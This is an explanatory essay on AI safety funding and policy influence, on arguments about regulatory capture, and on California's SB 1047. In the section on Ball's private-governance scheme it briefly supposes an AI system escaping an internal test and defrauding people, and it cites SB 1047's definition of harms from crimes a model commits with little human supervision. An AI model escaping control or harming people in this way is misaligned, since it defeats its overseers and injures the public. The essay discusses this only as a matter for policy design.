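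Horizon replies that the host offices decide what fellows work on. It takes no policy positions, does not screen applicants for ideology, and turns down donors who seem to want a particular policy outcome. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Open Philanthropy had been "really hands-off" from the start, and that some former employees of AI companies are quite critical of those companies. A person close to the institute told the Examiner that fellows hold a wide range of views, and some have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI. Cause IQ, which compiles charities' tax filings, lists Michael Kratsios, later President Trump's science adviser, as a board member.

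All this makes a secret party line unlikely, but a programme can lean towards one view without screening applicants for it. If the people who hear about the programme and apply come largely from circles that worry about advanced AI, it will supply Congress with more people who share that worry than choosing engineers at random would.

### RAND and the executive order

Section 4 of the executive order that Biden signed on 30 October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government on their training and safety tests. In December Politico reported that staff at RAND, a research organisation that has long advised the US government, had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had been particularly involved in that section.

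Ted Cruz (2024), then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, set out the case against RAND in a September letter. Days before Biden signed his executive order on AI, RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, acknowledged that RAND was helping with it. Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND official, made six recommendations to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023, and Cruz found all six in the order. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on the risks of advanced AI. The Daily Beast puts Open Philanthropy's funding of RAND at $25 million.

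RAND said it made initial recommendations for some of the order's provisions, and that Matheny had no role in writing it. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) quotes RAND spokesman Jeffrey Hiday as saying that RAND exists to research important topics and share the results.

The drafts are the best evidence in the series that a donor-funded group influenced a particular rule. The overlap with Alstott's testimony is weaker evidence, since he gave that advice in public and others wanted similar things. In May, for example, Altman had asked Congress for safety tests.

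Cruz also claimed that the order would protect established AI companies, but its reporting duty seems poorly suited to that. The duty applied above a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the figure in the EU's AI Act, so it fell on frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and it required reports rather than a licence. Much of the letter is about an alleged campaign by the Biden administration to censor social media, in which Cruz includes RAND's research on misinformation. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

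### A White House adviser and the chip controls

Matheny had earlier founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank. Open Philanthropy gave it $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of its funding. Matheny then served in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), based on freedom of information requests, shows that Matheny hired Benjamin Buchanan from CSET under the 1970 law to work on AI policy. Buchanan became one of the main architects of the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep.

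In this case, a donor's investment and a policy appear to match most closely. Moskovitz put money into Anthropic in early 2021, and limits on China's access to chips help American AI developers compete against Chinese ones. But Anthropic released no product until 2023, and many people in Washington wanted the controls for military reasons. Donors also did not end up paying Buchanan, since Georgetown continued to pay his salary and the government reimbursed the university every month. Buchanan told the Examiner that he had broken no law or ethics rule and had reported only to Biden and his senior aides. The Examiner adds that donors often fund people who already agree with them, so a shared view doesn't show that the donor dictated it.

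### London

Politico's European edition had published a similar story in September 2023. It linked Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's turn towards AI safety, and the international summit he was planning, to effective altruists and Silicon Valley. His government had put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced models, which became the AI Safety Institute. The taskforce's chairman, Ian Hogarth, was a technology investor who had put money into Anthropic. Since public money paid for the taskforce, the possible conflict lay mainly in his own investments. Governments have ordinary remedies for this, such as requiring officials to disclose and sell their holdings.

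### Who could profit

Cruz was wrong to call Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", since its money comes mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. It does, however, have several ties to the companies.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy committed a $30 million grant to OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit. The grant gave the foundation no shares and no claim on later profits. *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes at length a New York Times article reporting that Moskovitz fell out with OpenAI's leaders as the organization became more of a business.

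Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Huxiu's *起底Anthropic前史* (2026), a hostile history of Anthropic on a Chinese business site, traces the friendship between Karnofsky and Dario Amodei to 2008, when Amodei was a physics student who read Karnofsky's blog on charity. They later shared a house in San Francisco, and Amodei advised Open Philanthropy on science. A person in Karnofsky's position would have had personal and financial reasons to want Anthropic to do well, whatever he thought about AI risk.

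While RAND was helping with the executive order, Matheny sat on the five-member trust that oversees Anthropic. The trust's members hold no shares in the company, so he had a duty to Anthropic but no stake in its profits.

Moskovitz's investment is the largest tie. He took part in Anthropic's $124 million first funding round and was a non-voting observer on its board. In 2025 he moved his stake, then worth roughly $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. He could no longer profit personally from those shares, but the foundation's future budget now depended heavily on Anthropic's share price. The stake was worth billions by the time the company went public in November 2026. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, estimates that the next wave of money will be $40 billion a year and that it depends on two companies' share listings.

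It is unclear which policies this interest favours. A strict limit on AI development would presumably lower the value of Anthropic's shares along with other AI companies', but a rule that burdened its competitors more than Anthropic would raise it. One test of whether the foundation acts for profit is whether its grantees prefer the second kind of rule. Neither Politico's critics nor Cruz tried to show that they do.

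Moskovitz told the Times that he and Tuna had invested in Anthropic "to promote safety", and he has said publicly that AI, including Anthropic's, is advancing too quickly for society to control. The foundation's staff do not deny that their grants have affected policy. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker who posts as lukeprog wrote that most concrete progress on the worst AI risks had come from dozens of people working "mostly behind-the-scenes for years". His examples included export controls, government AI safety institutes and a draft of the EU's code of practice.

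### How the sums compare with industry lobbying

Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, according to Lazzaro. Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent nonprofit, about 4% of that amount. Wei and colleagues noted that industry also hired most of Washington's AI lobbyists in 2023. By 2026, companies and their executives were also putting much larger sums into elections. Common Dreams reports that one super PAC opposed to AI regulation had raised $140 million, although safety donors were spending on elections too.

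The gap narrows if we count grants to think tanks. CSET's grants came to about $32 million a year, close to half of what the five companies spent on lobbying, and RAND received grants too. The comparison is rough because both figures cover more than AI. The companies lobbied on tax, antitrust and many other issues, and CSET studied many technologies. The lobbying total also excludes research the companies paid for.

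Money is a poor measure of influence, because a fellow already works in the senator's office and can write a memo on AI the same day, while a lobbyist has to ask for a meeting. Others funded government staff before AI safety donors did. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) describes how Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic initiative of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, indirectly paid the salaries of staff in the White House science office while Schmidt was heavily invested in AI companies. In December 2023 Politico reported that technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, were also helping to pay for AI fellows in Congress. An objection on principle to the Horizon fellowship would apply to these arrangements too.

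### Who is behind the fear of AI? The claims of autumn 2026

The argument revived in September 2026, when warnings from AI companies grew more urgent. In a post on X, Bass (2026) described a loop in which Anthropic's success enriches Moskovitz's foundation, whose grants pay for groups that evaluate AI models and for journalism about AI risk. In his account, the journalism spreads alarm and makes Anthropic look important, which raises the value of the foundation's stake in the company. Bass valued that stake at more than $7.7 billion and called for a congressional investigation. Wise (2026) reported in *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* that METR, the evaluator Bass singled out, denies taking money from Anthropic.

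The shares and grants exist, but Bass offers little evidence that the money changes what the recipients conclude. The timing also counts against him, because Moskovitz's foundation was funding CSET with money from Facebook by 2019, two years before Anthropic existed. Anthropic's rise may have given these groups more money, but it can't explain why Moskovitz began funding them.

In the Stanford Review article *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Wang (2026) alleges a "premeditated effort" behind a July 2026 open letter from AI company employees. His evidence is mostly associations. For example, Page Hedley, who leads one of two nonprofits that helped organise the letter, has had an account on an effective altruist forum since 2015, spoke at one of the movement's conferences in 2016, and later worked for a philanthropic group that had received $17.9 million from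 the foundation of the cryptocurrency trader Sam Bankman-Fried. These facts show that the organisers knew each other and shared a philosophy, but people who agree about a danger would normally campaign together, and none of this shows that anyone was paid to hold a view.

Ahmed (2026), in *Behind the AI 'Extinction' Power Bid*, made the more general accusation that AI companies were using unproven warnings to justify restrictions on smaller rivals. Josh Marshall, in Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, found it bizarre that an industry would call its product both essential and quite likely to exterminate us. He observed that effective altruists and people with related ideas were everywhere, both among those building AI and those warning about it.

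The blogger Scott Alexander, who is sympathetic to effective altruism, replied to such theories in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, in which more than half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 10 per cent or higher. Dario Amodei was debating the dangers of superintelligence in 2013, before he worked in the technology industry. In 2017, as an adviser at OpenAI, Hedley proposed a coalition of AI laboratories to avoid an arms race. Several people have also made large sacrifices to leave AI companies and warn about them, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked about $2 million in OpenAI shares.

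People who already worry about the subject may be more likely to answer such surveys, so the exact proportions should be treated with some caution. Even so, Alexander's evidence is enough to reject the idea that companies invented the fear to sell their products or hinder competitors. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about Washington, because a sincere donor can still give one side of a real dispute far more staff and research than it would otherwise have.

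Some people who want much stronger action on AI are suspicious of the same ties for the opposite reason. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies to oppose them, and wants other people to lead. Bass, by contrast, thinks the Anthropic shares produce too much alarm. The shares alone are not enough evidence to decide between these views.

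### Corruption, lawful influence and disclosure

The articles and Cruz's letter contain no evidence of corruption in the strict sense, such as an official writing a clause at a donor's request to keep a salary or win a job. Salaries from Horizon, RAND's drafts and CSET's grants were lawful ways for a wealthy couple to give their concerns more weight in government. The jobs officials took after leaving government are also worth checking. According to Pirate Wires, most of Biden's senior AI officials went to universities and think tanks, and some to AI companies.

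Lawful influence can still be hard to see. The Examiner needed freedom of information requests to learn who paid Buchanan, and that law does not cover Congress, where many of the Horizon fellows worked. Horizon's income is also hard to trace. The Examiner reports that a Moskovitz foundation gave it $11.8 million in 2023, while Cause IQ lists total contributions of $3.9 million that year, perhaps because the foundation and Horizon account for multi-year grants differently. According to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, Horizon received $7.5 million through National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million through Vanguard Charitable in 2024. Both manage donor-advised funds, which let a donor recommend a grant without being named in the recipient's public filing.

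A few rules would address most of the complaint. Every congressional office and agency could publish the names of staff paid by outsiders, along with the original donor, the amount and each person's last employer. An organisation that pays government staff could be required to name the people behind gifts from donor-advised funds. Agencies could publish any draft text they accept from outside groups, which would have revealed RAND's role in October 2023 instead of December. Fellows could stay out of decisions that directly affect a recent employer or a company in which their funder holds shares. The last rule would be awkward in practice, because a foundation with a large stake in Anthropic has an interest in almost every AI bill.

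Disclosure would not satisfy those who object to the fellows' priorities. To address that objection, Congress would have to hire its own experts or draw on a wider set of funders. Zwetsloot agrees about hiring. He told the Chronicle that fellowships are "not a long-term solution by themselves" and that government needs permanent in-house expertise. Until it has that, an office that gives up its fellow will probably take more of its technical advice from the companies.

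## "AI regulation is unsafe": the argument from government failure, 2024

Some people accept that AI could cause a catastrophe but still do not want governments to regulate it. *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (Tabarrok, 2024) makes the fullest case for this view. Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes the economics blog Maximum Progress, distinguishes misuse, in which people do harm with AI, from misalignment, in which an AI system acts against human interests. He argues that governments would manage both badly because politicians look no further than the next election, favour organised groups and compete with other countries for military power. He concedes that AI companies have poor incentives too, but thinks advocates of regulation must also give some reason to believe that governments would reliably improve those incentives.

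Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI, objected in the comments on Tabarrok's essay that advocates already know this. Their position, he wrote, is that "regulation often sucks or misfires, but we have to try", because the outcome without regulation is worse. He added that he had thought regulatory capture was the most likely result of his own policy work, and had seriously questioned whether the work was helping.

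The AI researcher Richard Ngo was not satisfied, because he had seen almost no papers, talks or blog posts on how capture might make a catastrophe more likely. He also distrusted the step from "we are probably doomed" to "we must try something", since people who expect disaster may be wrong, and drastic action could then ruin a future that would have gone well. Kokotajlo compared regulation to surgery on a patient who will otherwise probably die. Surgeons have some idea of how often an operation kills the patient, but no one has a comparable figure for AI regulation, so the dispute depends on whether Tabarrok's premises are true.

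### Short horizons

The first premise is that most of the harm from a global catastrophe would fall outside any one country's borders and after its current leaders have left office. Tabarrok cites public debt, which governments pass on to later generations, and climate change, where they subsidise fossil fuels and neglect remedies such as a carbon tax.

A commenter called cousin_it asked why anyone would then entrust the problem to companies, which care about next quarter's profit. Tabarrok replied that companies look further ahead than politicians because the price of an asset reflects its future income. A retiring farmer, for example, won't exhaust the soil in his last season because that would lower the price of his farm, whereas a politician about to leave office has no such asset to sell.

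The farmer protects the soil because the buyer would otherwise pay less for the land. Most victims of an AI disaster would never have bought anything from the company or owned its shares, and shareholders can lose no more than the company is worth. Markets may therefore lead a company to plan for its long-term profits and still ignore most of the harm it could do to others. The reply also assumes that politicians care only about themselves. As cousin_it pointed out, if that were true, they would obey the highest bidder and elections would be pointless.

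The premise also depends on when the danger arrives. A president can easily ignore a catastrophe 30 years away, but not one that might happen within four years. Kokotajlo suspected that Tabarrok assumed artificial general intelligence was a decade or more away.

Tabarrok also claimed that no government would seriously consider regulating misalignment. This was too pessimistic even in April 2024. That month the US commerce secretary announced that Paul Christiano, known for his research on misalignment, would take a senior post at the government's AI safety institute. An employee of the British institute told Tabarrok that it was studying misalignment as well as misuse, but admitted that this felt accidental and easy to lose. President Trump revoked the executive order on AI in January 2025, which supports that caution.

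### Organised interests

Tabarrok expects governments to protect well-organised groups, such as copyright holders and drivers' unions, from AI before they protect humanity. His evidence is the Senate hearing of May 2023 at which Sam Altman proposed licensing. Senator Amy Klobuchar asked about payments to local news organisations, and Marsha Blackburn asked about royalties for the country singer Garth Brooks. Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's old statement that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then added, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs."

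Dean Ball, a policy researcher at the free-market Mercatus Center, develops the same worry in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He observes that technology companies have seldom lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. He is more concerned about the professions that AI threatens, including teaching, medicine, law, finance and the media, which together are among the most powerful interests in American politics. A single regulator for all advanced AI would give each of them one place to lobby. They might ask, for example, that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with their work. Ball thinks elected legislators should settle such conflicts openly instead of leaving them to a supposedly technical agency.

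This would differ from the capture that Altman's critics feared, because the rules would protect lawyers and broadcasters from AI instead of protecting OpenAI from its competitors. The rules would still become heavier, as in entry-barrier capture, but they would do little to prevent a catastrophe. A narrow mandate would help, because an agency allowed only to test whether models can design a biological weapon, for example, could not grant royalties.

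Several readers answered that safety advocates are an organised interest too, and that legislators will regulate AI anyway, so if these advocates stay away, the law will contain the royalties without the safety tests. One reader gave the example of Germany's support for solar research in the early 2000s, which greatly benefited the rest of the world. The people who campaigned for it did not also have to support Germany's restrictions on nuclear power. Tabarrok accepted much of this but maintained that even a specific campaign spreads a fear of AI that other groups can use to promote worse policies. The hearing is some evidence for that, since senators used a warning about extinction for their own purposes, but it doesn't show that the warning produced a bad law.

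### Military competition

Tabarrok next argues that governments would restrict private AI while building the most dangerous kinds themselves. He cites autonomous drones in Ukraine and Israel, and the US military's contracts with the AI companies Palantir and Anduril. He compares AI with nuclear technology, which governments regulated strictly at home while they raced to build weapons. The world ended up with nuclear arsenals and a stagnant nuclear power industry.

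The nuclear example shows that strict civilian rules don't prevent an arms race, but those rules can't have caused the nuclear arms race, because the United States had used nuclear weapons before any civilian nuclear industry existed. A reader also objected that a state can do very little about private AI and still spend heavily on military AI. Companies now do much of the basic research for commercial reasons, so a rule that slowed them would probably slow the military too.

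Ngo had a related fear that very strong controls might lead to totalitarian government, or put officials in charge of aligning AI when companies would have done it better. The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic revived the worry about totalitarianism in 2026. Wei Dai, another commenter, whose parents had lived under totalitarianism, thought instead that advanced AI itself made totalitarianism more likely, and he supported a pause partly to allow time to prevent it.

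### The environmental review law

Tabarrok's best historical example is the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which took effect in 1970. It requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a major project before approving it, but not to choose the cleanest option. Opponents can sue if the study is inadequate, so a review can delay a project for years. Tabarrok treats the environmental movement of the 1970s as a reasonable upper limit on what AI safety campaigners could achieve, because it won sweeping laws that bind the government.

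Tabarrok argues that the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) now obstructs the shift to clean energy. Oil and gas projects have exemptions that solar and wind farms lack, as do highways compared with high-speed rail. The paperwork is also a heavier burden for Terraform Industries, a start-up that makes fuel using solar power, than for Shell. Environmental campaigners got the legal powers they asked for, but organised interests later used those powers for their own ends. Tabarrok expects the same from AI rules because many of them, like NEPA, would require a permit before anyone builds something.

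A reader replied that one failure proves little, and listed laws he thought had worked, such as the Clean Air Act, the bans on leaded petrol and ozone-depleting chemicals, and the Sarbanes–Oxley Act on company accounts. Neither he nor Tabarrok counted successes and failures systematically. The laws on the reader's list work differently from NEPA. A ban on leaded petrol applies to established producers, and anyone can measure whether the lead has gone. NEPA prescribes a procedure for new projects, while an old coal plant can keep running without a fresh review. An AI law would repeat this mistake if it made every new model wait for approval while older and perhaps less safe ones stayed on sale.

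Such a law would also be hard to correct. Dickinson describes how American rulemaking has accumulated so many procedures that agencies often avoid it and rely on informal guidance instead. An agency that avoids rulemaking might never raise an outdated compute threshold.

### Disclosure, licensing and a halt

Tabarrok writes about regulation in general, but Kokotajlo said he would not campaign for "more regulation" in general. His minimum proposal was mandatory reporting. Companies would tell the public what their internal systems can do, so that nobody could run a secret project. They would also publish the goals and limits they intend each system to have and their reasons for believing it has them, so that outsiders could see how weak those reasons are.

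The premises about short horizons and organised interests have much less force against this proposal. Once a company has published a report, journalists, researchers and courts can use it even if the responsible official has lost interest. A competitor would also gain little from capturing a duty to publish. But NEPA also requires little more than studying and publishing risks, and it became an obstacle because projects could not proceed until the study was finished and had survived a challenge in court. A reporting law for AI could avoid this by letting a company release its model without waiting for anyone to approve the report.

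Nearly all of Tabarrok's objections apply to licensing. Officials decide who may build, which gives AI companies and professions threatened by AI a reason to lobby them. Applicants must wait, as they do under NEPA, and the military can exempt itself. Kokotajlo shared part of this concern. He thought the mix of tests and safeguards then popular in Washington had a high risk of regulatory capture and might lead to a "selective pause" that exempted the large companies it was most important to stop. His disillusionment about this was one reason he left OpenAI.

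A halt to the most advanced development leaves fewer details for industry to shape in its favour, which Kokotajlo saw as its main attraction. But he doubted it would happen because he thought the companies were too powerful. A halt would still need a definition of what must stop, a list of exemptions and a way to decide when to resume. The premise about military competition is most damaging here, because a halt that exempts defence projects could leave armed forces with the most capable systems. Kokotajlo's most ambitious idea, a single United Nations project whose member countries would vote on each major training run, is meant to address this by limiting governments too. It would require more cooperation between rival powers than Tabarrok thinks their incentives allow.

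A halt also does the most harm if the fear is mistaken. Matthew Barnett, another commenter, noted that about 0.7 per cent of people died each year before the pandemic. If advanced AI would have prevented those deaths, a one-year pause would have to lower the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.7 percentage points to benefit people alive today. Kokotajlo guessed that a pause just as artificial general intelligence arrived would improve the odds by at least ten percentage points. Barnett doubted this because he put the total risk at not much more than 10 per cent.

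If Kokotajlo's guess about the risk is right, the pause would narrowly pass Barnett's test even if government failure destroyed nine-tenths of its benefit, but on Barnett's view of the risk, even modest failures could make it fail. If the exemptions made a catastrophe more likely, the pause would be harmful on either man's estimate of the total risk. People who disagree about whether to trust governments are therefore often disagreeing about how dangerous AI is.

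### What makes AI prone to capture

In *AI safety and regulatory capture*, Metcalf (2025) argues for caution about safety rules without rejecting them. He thinks the field has "enormous potential" for capture, which he describes as powerful organisations using regulation to enrich themselves unjustly. His definition is wider than Carpenter and Moss's because the organisation need not belong to the regulated industry, so it would cover the professions in Ball's forecast.

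According to a summary on the Longterm Wiki, a reference site about AI risk, Metcalf argues in *AI safety and regulatory capture* that AI regulation is prone to capture because the technology is complex, the stakes are high and power is concentrated in a few large firms. He expects captured rules to entrench those firms, reduce competition and create unjust barriers for smaller developers. The features are real, but they don't show whether capture will make a rule weaker or stricter. A company that understands its models far better than the regulator does can use that advantage to argue that an expensive test is unnecessary, or just as easily that competitors should have to take it.

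The R Street Institute adds detail on how entry-barrier capture might happen. Companies that expect a harsh law may enter politics early to shape it. They can use their expertise to influence legal definitions so that compliance costs fall on other kinds of developer. Large firms have already paid for their lobbying operations, while the entrepreneurs who would suffer most have not yet founded their companies and so have no lobbyists. This last point is good and applies to any rule with a fixed cost. But firms that keep overtaking one another may struggle to agree on a rule, especially when some publish their models and others sell access to them.

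According to the wiki's summary, Metcalf finds the existing proposals for preventing capture insufficient or poorly developed. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, funding for AI research and policy that does not depend on industry, stricter transparency and ethics requirements, and better access to policymakers for civil society groups. Most of these remedies need a legislature's support and funding, so they will be hardest to obtain where industry is already most influential. However, some can be adopted before any licensing law. For example, an agency that hires its own engineers first will rely less on the companies' engineers when it writes the rules.

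R Street prefers "private ordering", in which industry bodies, insurers and other private organisations set and enforce standards. It argues that a certifier whose assurances are worthless will lose customers, and offers credit-rating agencies as a model. They are a poor model, because the companies that issue bonds usually pay for the ratings, and before the 2008 financial crisis the agencies gave top ratings to mortgage securities that later collapsed. Market discipline works best when a bad certificate harms the customer. An AI catastrophe would mostly harm other people, who could not respond by taking their business elsewhere.

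### Private regulators with a government licence

Ball's proposal tries to keep the competition while leaving the government some control. It builds on the idea of regulatory markets. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) argued that public regulators were too slow, too poorly funded and too confined to single countries to regulate AI. In 2023, Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that each company be required to choose among several licensed private regulators. Ball acknowledges in a note that his scheme would cover Anthropic.

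Under Ball's plan, a legislature would create a commission made up of the heads of government bodies with technical expertise and people appointed by Congress and the president, ideally from outside government. The commission would license private bodies that showed technical competence and independence from industry. Each private body would publish safety and security standards, certify the developers that met them and audit those developers once a year. The commission could inspect these bodies and withdraw their licences, but it would have no general power to write rules. This limit is meant to keep professions from using the commission to protect their work. For example, the commission could not require a lawyer to check a chatbot's advice.

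Developers would join voluntarily. In return, if someone misused a certified developer's model, the victims could not sue the developer for damages unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball defends this protection by comparing AI to electricity and the telephone. A fraudster's victims can't sue the phone company, and he thinks making AI developers pay for everything people do with their models would destroy the industry. He also objects that judges and juries without technical knowledge would otherwise set the first safety standards, in whatever order the cases arrived.

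Companies might choose the most lenient regulator, and Ball's remedy is collective punishment. If companies A and B both use a lax private regulator and B's model causes a major harm, the commission can withdraw the regulator's licence, and both companies lose their legal protection. Each company therefore has a reason to avoid a regulator with careless clients. Ball calls this "a blunt instrument". It would be hard to use if most of the leading developers had chosen the same regulator, because the commission would have to strip protection from nearly the whole industry and would face heavy pressure not to.

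For the staff of the private bodies, Ball suggests rules on selling shares in AI companies, a ban on board members who recently worked in the industry, and a limit on the proportion of employees with industry experience. He is less careful about funding, arguing that Congress often underfunds agencies, such as the bureau that enforces the chip export controls, and that philanthropists would readily pay for private regulators. The largest donor in the field holds a stake in Anthropic, so philanthropic funding would revive the complaints about conflicts of interest that began with Politico's reporting in 2023. Ball names the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, as an example of a body that already helps companies share safety information.

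The plan would probably reduce entry-barrier capture. No private body could forbid a company to build a model, and a start-up that disliked one regulator could try another or remain under ordinary liability law. There might also be separate standards for open models. If certification were expensive, large firms would still have some advantage, because they would have legal protection that their uncertified competitors lacked.

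Capture that weakens regulation is a greater risk with private regulators than with a public agency, since companies pick their own regulator and can decline to have one. *Both eyes open* (2023), which models incentives in regulatory markets, warns that companies may find ways to reward regulators for approving their systems, and that the prize for being first could outweigh anything the government offers. It still expects many private regulators to resist capture better than a single public one, but it doesn't include capture in its model or claim to have solved the problem. Much would depend on Ball's commission, whose members would answer to the same politicians Tabarrok distrusts. Its job would at least be smaller than a licensing agency's, and the public could judge it by whether it ever withdrew a licence.

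The scheme is also weakest on loss of control, the danger that safety advocates fear most. Ball keeps ordinary liability for harm a company causes through its own use of a model, for example if a system escapes from an internal test and defrauds people. That is sensible, but it means the legal shield gives companies no reason to seek certification against loss of control. For misuse, the full shield would cover even enormous disasters. Ball suggests a variant that ends or weakens protection above $500 million in damage, which would be better. He admits that the scheme could still succumb to corruption or inertia, and that avoiding this often depends more on culture than on design.

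### Reforming institutions and building resilience

Tabarrok takes governments' incentives as more or less fixed. By contrast, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, regard the established institutions of knowledge, work and government as a source of stability, but think they need serious reform to keep serving their purpose. Their essay also announced STABL, a nonprofit research organisation that will study how fast AI is advancing and what slows its effects on society.

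The title refers to a chart that plots how seriously people take AI's power to transform society against how seriously they take the obstacles in its way. Many AI executives are high on the first axis and low on the second because they expect superintelligence to remove the obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues want to be high on both. Two of the three had already compared AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit the pace of transformation more than the models' abilities do.

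They favour many defences against AI risk and consider resilience the most neglected. Resilience is society's ability to withstand and recover from an attack or accident, for instance through hospital backup systems or laboratories that can detect an outbreak early. Much of Tabarrok's argument doesn't apply to such measures. They don't require officials to decide who may build AI, so they are of little use to a company that wants to exclude its competitors, and they remain useful if the catastrophe never comes. His first premise still applies, because politicians get little credit for a disaster that a backup system prevented.

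Resilience is also a better defence against misuse than against losing control of AI altogether, since society can't recover from a catastrophe that leaves nobody able to rebuild. Institutional reform takes years, which governments may have if Kapoor and colleagues are right about the pace of change. If the danger comes much sooner, as Kokotajlo thinks it could, governments will have to act through existing institutions, and a reporting duty requires less of those institutions than a licensing agency does.

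## California's SB 1047 and SB 53, 2024 to 2025

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them, hire outside auditors and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law under which developers mainly publish how they manage such risks. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced both bills. Critics said each bill would help large AI companies and hurt start-ups, and we can check the text of both for clauses that would do so.

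### What SB 1047 required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 computing operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. Biden's executive order had used the same compute threshold without a minimum cost. A company that adapted a covered model would also count as a developer if it used at least 3 × 10^25 further operations and spent more than $10 million on them. *SB 1047*, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of an earlier draft, lists no minimum cost for adaptation. With the minimum added, small firms would not fall under the bill merely because computing got cheaper.

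From 2027, a state agency would have revised SB 1047's compute thresholds every year, but the bill fixed the dollar minimums and adjusted them only for inflation. Only the legislature could therefore have extended the bill to a company that spent less than $100 million training a model. This partly answers the fear that an agency would later lower the threshold.

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, build a way to shut it down, and publish a protocol for testing it. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or harm on that scale from crimes a model committed with little human supervision. The bill would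 have banned release if the risk was unreasonable. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general.

Under SB 1047, developers would not have needed the state's permission to train or release a model, but the attorney general could have sued them afterwards for violations. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 per cent for later violations. For a model whose computing cost $100 million, those limits would have been $10 million and $30 million.

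SB 1047 therefore gave no official the power over market entry that is central to Stigler's theory. One clause could still have favoured the leading companies. It let a court consider whether a developer's safety protocol was worse than those of companies with comparably powerful models when judging whether the developer had taken reasonable care. A newcomer that crossed the threshold might have had to match practices that richer companies had chosen.

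The bill would also have created a nine-member board to approve the agency's regulations, with one seat for the AI industry and another for open-source developers. Members could not have a financial interest in any company the board regulated, so nobody with shares in OpenAI or Google could have taken the industry seat.

### Who supported SB 1047 and who opposed it

Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, describes the campaign for SB 1047 from the supporters' side, using anonymous sources who worked to pass it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. According to Fortune (2024), critics including the firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen said the bill could stifle innovation. Elon Musk and his AI company, xAI, supported it.

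Anthropic changed its position on SB 1047 after legislators amended the bill, partly in response to the company's suggestions. Amodei later told KQED that Anthropic had "mixed feelings" about the original bill because it feared that precise testing requirements would be too rigid and soon go out of date. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) quotes Amodei's 21 August letter to Newsom, in which he wrote that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic was not certain of this and still found some provisions concerning or ambiguous.

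| Company or investor | Position on SB 1047 | What entry-barrier capture would predict |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Support, as a market leader with closed models |
| Google | Opposed | Support, as a large established company |
| Meta | Opposed | Opposition, because it released models openly |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Opposition, because it invests in start-ups |
| Anthropic, before the amendments | Undecided, with objections | Support |
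| Anthropic, after the amendments | Cautious support | Support |
| Elon Musk and xAI | Supported | Unclear, because xAI was new but well funded |

Alexander goes too far in writing that the opposition of three of the biggest AI companies proved the bill's critics "exactly wrong" about capture. As Carpenter and Moss point out, an entry barrier can set some firms in an industry against others, so a split among companies doesn't rule out such a barrier. But OpenAI and Google fought the bill even though they were among the companies with the most to gain from a barrier against newcomers. Anthropic, the developer whose support came closest to the critics' prediction, gave it only after legislators had eased the bill's requirements.

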